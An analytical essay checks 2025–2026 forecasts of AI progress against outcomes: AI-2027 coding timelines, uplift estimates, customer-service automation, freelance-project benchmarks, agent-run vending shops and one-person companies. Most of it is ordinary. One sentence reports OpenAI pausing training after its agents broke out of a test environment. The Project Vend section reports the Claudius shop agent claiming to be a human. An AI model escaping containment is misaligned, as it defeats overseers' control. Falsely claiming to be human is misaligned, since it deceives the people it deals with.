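| 80% time horizon grows along the scenario's curve | 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve, 0.66 times the pace of the one first published |
| AI speeds up research on AI software | Behind schedule |

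SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario appeared, and the forecasters expected 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than 13. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, concludes that the forecast was remarkably close. It lists Opus 4.1 at 80% in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% in late September. The two scores for Opus 4.1 probably come from different test set-ups, and the 5.5-point difference between them is more than twice the 2.5-point gain.

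The forecasters concluded that, overall, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This number depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

If AI 2027 puts an event m months after its publication and real progress runs at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, the event arrives m/p months after publication. An event placed at 18 months would arrive after about 28 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, or 24 months at 75%. The formula assumes a constant pace, although in the scenario AI accelerates its own development.

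By summer 2026 the forecasters had raised their estimate from 65% to about 75%, within a range of 70 to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions AI Futures Project scored. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. The forecasters considered their early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and their mid-2026 chapter a miss. In the mid-2026 chapter the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which had not happened.

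### The expert panel and 15 hard problems

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what the best AI would score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed, so the result for 2026 will be at least that high.

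The forecast did miss, but by less than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they did together. The problems also change over time, so the same model could score lower on the next set.

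Forecasters also sometimes guess too high. In a separate survey, respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. Epoch AI noted that people who expected AI to match human abilities before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but it did not think the overestimates for 2025 should change the views of forecasters as a group by much. An error of several points in a benchmark forecast may reveal little about when programming will be automated.

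### More code, fewer finished products

A field study of 802 developers, reported by He and colleagues in July 2026, found that they produced 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which somebody usually reviews before merging it. Counting pull requests measures activity but not the size of each change, since a pull request may correct a spelling mistake or add a feature that took weeks.

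Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper end, the number of releases per unit of coding activity fell to less than half the previous level (1.3 / 2.8 = 0.46). MIT Sloan's summary of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

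The gap is what one would expect if AI speeds up only some steps. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and find people who want it. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the main limits on progress. Some of the extra code may also have little value, because software that nobody would have bothered to write before AI made it easier is unlikely to attract many users. Releases may also lag behind coding by some months, in which case the gap will shrink.

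Measured speed-ups from AI are smaller than most programmers would guess. In a randomised trial by METR using AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast at coding. The difference matters because the best-known forecasts of automated programming use this speed-up as an input.

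### When companies could do without human programmers

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an automated coder. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company will have to make that choice, so outsiders will have to infer whether the forecast came true.

The forecasters' dates became later during 2025, then earlier in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each date became about 18 months earlier in three months, a slippage of −6. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to new time horizon measurements and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated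 coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

In August the group turned to another method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

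date = today + D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which a company has an automated coder, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo used 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D. The table counts from August 2026 and shows what the formula gives when u changes but U and D stay the same.

| Uplift today | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the top of METR's range | 6.6 | May 2029 |
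| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4, the Anthropic survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. However, the lower figure is the median of 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the higher is a geometric mean from a later survey. The forecasters adjusted for an unusually strong model and then chose a longer doubling time, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

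Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. This gave Kokotajlo some confidence, though the forecasters admitted they might have picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered his probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. This assumption may well be wrong, since OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer after its agents broke out of a test environment. If it is wrong, a missed date would not count against the forecasters.

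### The November revision

The same group moved its dates again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier in less than three months.

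The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews with employees and examine internal data. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4%.

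A one-year revision is large given this evidence. Different analyses of the data gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions kept other companies from learning how to go faster. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic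 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues also put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic or from METR's study of Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is unusual or its employees exaggerate, those dates will all be wrong.

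Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the speed-up had already exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

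Employees report gains far larger than even a doubling of progress. According to The Indian Express, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR in interviews and informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. These estimates may be too high, but they could also be roughly right for individual tasks while other steps limit the company's overall progress, as in the studies of pull requests and releases.

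### What the sceptics dispute

The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He expects something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also thinks the November revisions came too late, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was too cautious given that Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report.

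Naam argues that the forecasts were too optimistic. AI 2027 forecast that agents would complete tasks several months long by late 2026, at least on the kind of task METR measures. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the real research tasks that agents reliably complete at OpenAI and Google. If task length doubled every four months, agents would close even that gap in a little over two years. Naam's main objection is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is growing slowly.

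Naam and AI Futures Project are measuring partly different things. Naam measures how often an agent finishes a task, while AI Futures Project's uplift covers everything a programmer gets done with AI, including work in which she corrects the agent halfway. A researcher who runs four agents at once can work much faster even if each of them regularly needs her help. Uplift can therefore grow quickly while reliability grows slowly, but an automated coder would have to work without human help.

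OpenAI's own target is later and less ambitious than the November forecasts. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 that would make human researchers unnecessary. OpenAI has not published a success rate that its researcher must reach. It does publish how often agents complete long tasks and how often people step in, and those figures will be a better test of the target than another announcement that the company has met it.

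## Customer service: what was forecast and what happened

Companies count automated customer service contacts in several ways, and the choice of method can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. Customer service should otherwise be easy to forecast, because most of its tasks are short, companies write down the rules for them, and managers already count contacts and staff.

### What counts as automated

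When AI answers a customer, it may solve the problem, hand the customer over to an employee, or do neither. In the last case the customer may give up or phone the next day. Suppose 1,000 customers complain to a phone company about their bills. An AI agent answers 700 of them, and the other 300 go straight to an employee. The agent hands over 280 of its 700 conversations. Of the 420 that it finishes alone, it solves the problem in 250. The company could report any of these rates:

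| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by AI | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Contained (AI conversations that never reach an employee) | 420 / 700 | 60% |
| Deflected (all complaints that never reach an employee) | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| Resolved, out of AI conversations | 250 / 700 | 36% |
| Resolved, out of all complaints | 250 / 1,000 | 25% |

Companies use the terms "containment" and "deflection" differently. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2022) uses both to mean automating a full interaction. It also describes partial containment, in which AI takes the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling before an employee takes over. This can save up to a third of the employee's time, but the employee still has to solve the problem.

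A company can easily measure containment from its own logs, but to measure resolution it has to ask customers or check whether they come back. It can also raise containment without resolving more problems, by making employees harder to reach.

Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 73% used self-service at some point, but only 14% of issues were fully resolved there. Even for issues that customers called "very simple", the share was 36%. Resolution rates also varied by type of problem. According to BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot*, customers who used a chatbot in the winter of 2022–23 resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes.

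Better figures may be coming if AI vendors start to charge per resolution, because their contracts will have to define what counts as one. Zendesk's *72% of UK Business Leaders Expect AI Agents to Outnumber Human Agents* reports that 81% of British business leaders agree that vendors should charge for verified outcomes, such as resolutions. Zendesk sells customer-service software and has an interest in the subject.

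### One in ten interactions by 2026

In August 2022 Gartner forecast that AI would automate 10% of contact-centre interactions by 2026, up from about 1.6%, and would cut labour costs by $80 billion that year. Gartner put the number of contact-centre workers at 17 million, so the saving is about $4,700 per worker. If automating a tenth of interactions saved a tenth of labour costs, the average worker would have to cost $47,000 a year. That seems high for a worldwide average, so Gartner probably also expected large savings from partial automation.

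No published figure gives the worldwide share of interactions that AI automates. The nearest measure is the share of customers who used a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, which was 8% in the winter of 2022–23 (Gartner, 2023) and 7% in February and March 2026 (Gartner, 2026). Automation was forecast to grow sixfold, but chatbot use did not grow, which suggests that the forecast was wrong. The evidence is not conclusive, because the forecast and the surveys use different denominators. If half of all service interactions took place on company websites, 7% of the total would be 14% of those that reach a contact centre. Customers may also not count a telephone voice system as a chatbot.

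The $80 billion saving is even harder to check, because it depends on what companies would have paid without AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, 21% of whom said their organisations had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If the organisations that made cuts are of typical size, the cuts amount to 3.5% of all staff, or about 600,000 of the 17 million workers. Cutting that many jobs would save $80 billion a year only if each job cost about $134,000 a year.

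Companies also save money when the same staff handle more contacts, and 45% of the leaders reported a hiring freeze. But total spending shows no large saving. Gartner (2026) found that service budgets had risen by 2% while spending on AI had risen by 38%. The $80 billion forecast was probably much too high, but nobody has the data to confirm this.

### Abandoned cuts and rehiring by 2027

In June 2025 Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2027 half of the organisations that "expected to significantly reduce their customer service workforce" would abandon those plans. Checking this would require identifying the organisations that had such plans in 2025 and later asking them whether they had abandoned them. Gartner has published no follow-up, and its announcement did not define "significantly" or say whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year.

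The available surveys are consistent with the forecast but don't confirm it. In autumn 2025, 31% of service leaders had made AI-related layoffs or planned them through the first quarter of 2027, according to Gartner (2026). In the 2026 survey that Gibson reports, 20% were using forced staff reductions. Some of the others may have dropped their plans, or they may not have acted yet. The share that had cut staff because of AI hardly changed, from 20% in Gartner (2025) to 21%.

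Gartner (2026) made a similar-sounding forecast in February 2026, but about companies that did cut staff and attributed the cuts to AI. It predicted that half of them would rehire people for similar work under different job titles by 2027. Gibson reports that 7% of the leaders surveyed had rehired after earlier reductions and another 11% planned to within 18 months. These percentages include organisations that never cut anyone, so they can't be compared directly with Gartner's 50%. If all the rehiring happened at the 21% of organisations that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those had already rehired. The true share could be lower, because some organisations may have rehired after cuts unrelated to AI.

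Gartner (2025) also predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is very likely to be right, but it would be right even if each company kept only one human customer service employee, so it is little help in estimating how much AI will automate.

### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. According to OpenAI, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time employees. Customers were as satisfied with it as with employees, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

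Klarna's figure of 700 employees does not follow from its other figures. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 people. Klarna's figure could still be right if employees handle several chats at once or if the 11 minutes include waiting. But it is an estimate of how many employees would be needed to do the same work, not a count of lost jobs.

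Klarna also stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had presented the company's results using an AI-generated version of himself to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. According to *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a case study by the software vendor Perspective AI, he told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna had cut too much and was hiring people again for premium support.

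Klarna kept automating, though. In the same month, according to Customer Experience Dive, it reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier, with steady customer satisfaction. The comparison starts about a year before the assistant's launch, so AI may not explain the whole saving. By early 2026 Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 employees, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. It was also presenting human support as "VIP treatment". Klarna therefore automated more after it started hiring again, but it had misjudged how many people it would still need for the remaining work.

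Salesforce, which sells AI agents for customer service, reported a larger cut than the 16.7% average in Gartner's survey. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff by 44%, from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and he credited AI agents with handling "millions of conversations", Customer Experience Dive reported. Salesforce told CNBC in September 2025 that it had moved hundreds of employees to other work and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. The reduction of about 4,000 therefore isn't a count of layoffs. The number of conversations also doesn't measure how many problems the agents resolved.

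### Capability, cost and customer preference

A company may automate less than it planned because the AI can't do the work. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced more than 40 service employees with a chatbot, then reversed the cuts after finding that the chatbot was not good enough, according to ITPro's *Replacing workers with AI*.

An AI that can do the work may still give worse service on the hardest cases. Average satisfaction scores can hide this. If 95% of contacts are simple, poor service on the other 5% barely changes the average. Klarna's renewed hiring for premium support is consistent with this problem, although its published averages stayed level.

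AI may also cost too much. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved issue, more than many offshore employees, because data centres are getting more expensive, AI vendors need to make a profit, and harder cases require more computation. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* that only 4% of service organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI. Gartner (2026) reports that 24% of service leaders had shown any positive financial return. These figures are compatible because a project can make money but less than expected. High costs can also lead to staff cuts. Emily Potosky, an analyst at Gartner (2026), says companies are "cutting agents to fund AI", in which case a smaller workforce is not evidence that AI does the work.

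Many customers avoid company chatbots. In the survey where 7% had used one, 49% said they would have been willing to, but only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If 40% of a chatbot's new users have a bad experience, about 29% of all new users will not come back (0.4 × 0.73). Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, blames the disappointing results more on a mismatch with customers' expectations than on the technology. These causes are hard to separate, because customers who had a bad experience with a 2023 chatbot may avoid a much better one in 2026.

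Customers were also about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. When a customer asks ChatGPT how to return a parcel and never contacts the shop, AI has resolved a service issue, but the shop's automation rate doesn't include it.

### τ-bench: succeeding every time

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra introduced in 2024, tests capability without the effects of cost or customer preference. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging an item from an earlier order. The agent under test receives a rulebook and tools for reading and changing the database of a shop or an airline. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent that chats pleasantly and refunds the wrong item fails. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom company whose customers also have to act,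 for example by changing a setting on their phone.

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. To estimate it, researchers run the task n times, count the successes c, and compute C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark averages this estimate over all tasks. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had single-attempt success rates of 91.9% on the shop tasks and 99.3% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

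Two agents with the same single-attempt success rate of 92% can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose one agent has a 92% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. Its pass^8 is 0.92⁸, or 51%. Another agent always completes 84 of the tasks and completes the other 16 half the time. It also averages 92%, but its pass^8 is 84%. The second agent is much more useful to a company, which can send the 16 unreliable kinds of task to employees. With the first agent, any task might fail, so the company would have to check everything.

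The scores suggest that newer models can do much of the routine work when the rules are clear and the tools work. They don't measure how well an agent handles a company's contradictory records, old software or angry customers.

### AI that helps employees

AI can reduce the need for staff even if it never handles a whole conversation alone. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support employees at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, and the employees decided whether to use them. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare employees who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet.

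The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled employees gained about 30%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant used an early GPT model, so assistants built on newer models may have larger effects.

If workers handle 15% more issues per hour, a company needs 13% fewer hours for the same work (1 − 1/1.15), which is not far below the 16.7% average cut in Gartner's survey. Many companies could therefore have made most of their AI-related cuts with an assistant like this one, so their smaller workforces are weak evidence that AI agents can work alone.

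### What 80% by 2029 would require

In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2029 AI agents would "autonomously resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention", and that this would cut operating costs by 30%. Gartner did not define "common". If it means the issues that customers call very simple, 36% were resolved without human intervention in December 2023, and that share has to rise by seven to nine percentage points a year to reach 80% by 2029. The share for all issues rose only from 13% in Gartner (2020) to 14% in 2023, though companies had little access to capable AI agents in those years.

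The share of issues that AI resolves is the share that reaches it multiplied by its success rate. To resolve 80% of common issues, an agent with a 90% success rate would have to receive 89% of them. Even a perfect agent would have to receive 80%, far more than the 49% of customers who said in early 2026 that they would have been willing to use a chatbot. Companies could close the gap by having AI answer every contact first, but 87% of customers say access to a person is essential. Gartner also expects new rules on AI to raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028.

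Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) predicts that AI systems acting for customers will start half of all service requests by 2030. These systems have no reason to request a human employee, and they could send companies many simple requests. The share of requests handled automatically could then rise sharply while employees' workload stayed the same.

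The 30% cost cut is the harder part of the forecast to achieve. Labour makes up at most about 95% of a contact centre's costs. Even if AI were free, automating 80% of common issues would cut total costs by 30% only if those issues took up at least 39% of employees' time (0.30 / (0.8 × 0.95)). If AI costs half as much per issue as an employee, those issues would have to take up at least 79%. And if AI costs more than an offshore employee by 2030, as Gartner now expects, companies that use offshore staff would save nothing by replacing them.

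AI could plausibly resolve 80% of order tracking, password resets and similar requests by 2029 at companies where it answers first. If the forecast's "common" issues include billing disputes, AI would have to handle those much better than the chatbots of 2023 did, and far more customers would have to let it try.

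## Running a company: what was forecast and what happened

A forecast that AI will run companies can mean that agents complete whole office projects, that one person with agents runs a valuable business, or that large firms hand agents much of their daily work. Programs can check code, and written rules cover most refunds, but a company also has to design products, buy inventory, set prices and answer for its mistakes.

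### Whole projects for a paying client

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do a freelancer's job from the client's brief to the finished files. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed. The projects include 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

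The agent receives the brief and the client's files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues found detailed checklists inadequate, because work could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost all the work fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

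The newest scores in the table come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

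*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports a top score of 16.1% in July 2026. With so few projects, the true rate could be between about 11% and 21% from sampling error alone. The developers also improved the set-up for the three newest models, so that agents could operate more than 30 professional programs through the screen and work for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticised each draft. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the tools rather than the models.

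The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months. If they continued to rise at that rate, the best agent would complete half the projects in early 2027 and 80% by that summer. This is a very rough forecast, because it rests on two data points and the developers can't repeat a gain by adding the same tools again.

The time-horizon method can't give a better forecast here, because it depends on success rates falling as tasks take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

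Even a score of 100% would not mean that agents could replace office workers. The index leaves out projects that require talking to other people, and every brief contains enough information to finish the job. Brand and Burnham conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (2026) that such tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can automate a profession.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the agent uses a project board, a code repository, shared files and a chat program, and language models play its colleagues. A script gives partial credit for intermediate steps. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help, mainly the simpler ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so agents could probably complete far more of the tasks now.

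### Vending machines and an office shop

An agent running a business also has to stay coherent for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering products and keeping the machine stocked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to get products into the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist and, less than a quarter of the way through the log, announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent emergency emails about unauthorised charges.

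None of the steps was difficult. The model drew a false conclusion from one failure, and its later messages built on that conclusion.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real money. In a trial Anthropic described in June 2025, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, take notes, change prices and talk to customers on the office chat system.

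Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Employees talked the model, called Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although the model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests.

The second phase, published in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business made a profit this time, although the agent still made legal errors and people could still manipulate it. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees haggled with the shop for fun, which few people do. A real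 fraudster, however, would have more to gain and might try harder.

*AutoVend* (October 2026), a harder simulation, gives less encouraging results. Agents run a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and each restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed rule for controlling stock. Such rules, which shops used long before language models, typically reorder a product when its stock falls below a set level. An owner would therefore do better to leave restocking to the rule and give the agent work that no simple rule covers, such as writing to suppliers.

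### The one-person billion-dollar company

In May 2025, at an Anthropic conference, a reporter asked Dario Amodei when the first billion-dollar company run by one person would appear. He answered "2026", with 70 to 80% confidence, according to SUCCESS's *The Neurological Edge* (2026). He had in mind a business that makes money without "a lot of human-institution-centric stuff". A year later he said the forecast was on track, Eastern Eye reports.

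Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (1 October 2026) reported that industry analysts considered the idea right in direction but not yet literally true. If no such company appears by the end of December, the forecast will have a Brier score between 0.49 and 0.64, worse than the 0.25 from a 50% forecast.

The best-known candidate is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The New York Times called it a "$1.8 billion company with just two employees", but Amodei's forecast was for a company with one. The $1.8 billion is the revenue Medvi was on course to reach in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*, not the company's value. PYMNTS puts Medvi's profit margin at nearly three times the 5.5% of Hims & Hers, a competitor with 2,442 employees. That would give Medvi a profit of just under $300 million a year. A buyer might well pay more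 than a billion dollars for the company if that profit seemed likely to last.

Medvi's headcount also leaves out most of the people its business needs. Two employees can't prescribe, dispense and ship the drugs for a company of that size, so most of the people who do this must work for other firms. Medvi may show how much of a company's administration AI can do, but it also shows how much work a company can outsource. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* likewise finds the story less promising on closer inspection.

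J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that firms less than a year old once had seven to nine people and more recently had three or four, after a 20-year decline. Fortune attributes the decline to technology and the growing use of outside contractors for marketing, legal work and design. If a forecast counts only employees, a founder can meet it without AI by replacing staff with contractors.

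Other candidates are much further away. Maor Shlomo built the app-making service Base44 and sold it within months for $80 million, but by then it had a team of eight. The image generator Midjourney earns about $500 million a year with around 100 employees. Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee* describes Ben Broca, a founder who works alone and whose AI tools for entrepreneurs were on track for $10 million in revenue in 2026. For his company to be worth a billion dollars, investors would have to value it at 100 times that revenue.

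One-person businesses are nevertheless growing quickly. The payments company Stripe found that the number of solo operators with more than $1 million in revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million almost tripled. A billion-dollar valuation is harder to reach, partly because solo founders whose businesses grow tend to hire. Exame reports that the median first hire comes 399 days after founding. Also, if AI lets one person build a product in a few weeks, competitors can copy it just as fast, which lowers the company's valuation.

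Amodei's forecast could still technically come true if investors value a company at a billion dollars before its founder has hired anyone. That valuation would reflect investors' expectations more than agents' abilities.

### Gartner on agents in large firms

Among large firms, the most quoted forecast is that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner (2025) made this forecast in June, citing rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. The announcement also included a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which covered how much their organisations had invested in agents but not what they had cancelled.

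Scoring the forecast would require listing the projects that existed at a given date and finding out what became of them. It would also require defining an agent, because Gartner itself estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real one, and that the rest had renamed chatbots and older automation software. If firms cancel those renamed products, the forecast could come true without showing anything about real agents.

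The evidence so far suggests disappointment with agents but doesn't show how many projects firms have ended. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using vendors' agents thought the agents performed worse than promised. But a disappointed firm may switch vendors and keep the project. Fast adoption wouldn't refute the forecast of cancellations, since a firm that starts ten projects, cancels five and expands the rest adds to both adoption and cancellations.

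Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024, but it did not define what counts as a decision. If a firm's employees make 5,000 decisions a day and one agent approves 900 small orders, the agent makes 15% of all decisions (900 / 5,900). The firm would meet the forecast even though people still set every budget and choose every supplier. A different way of counting could make the agent's share almost zero.

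In June 2025, Gartner forecast that 33% of business software would include agents by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) forecast 40% by the end of 2026, at least a year earlier, though the two forecasts may define agents differently. The August forecast is a weak test of how much work agents do, because vendors can add agents that nobody uses.

### How many firms use AI

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that organisations were using AI, from chatbots to agents, in more of their business functions. The consultancy surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit had hardly changed from a year earlier.

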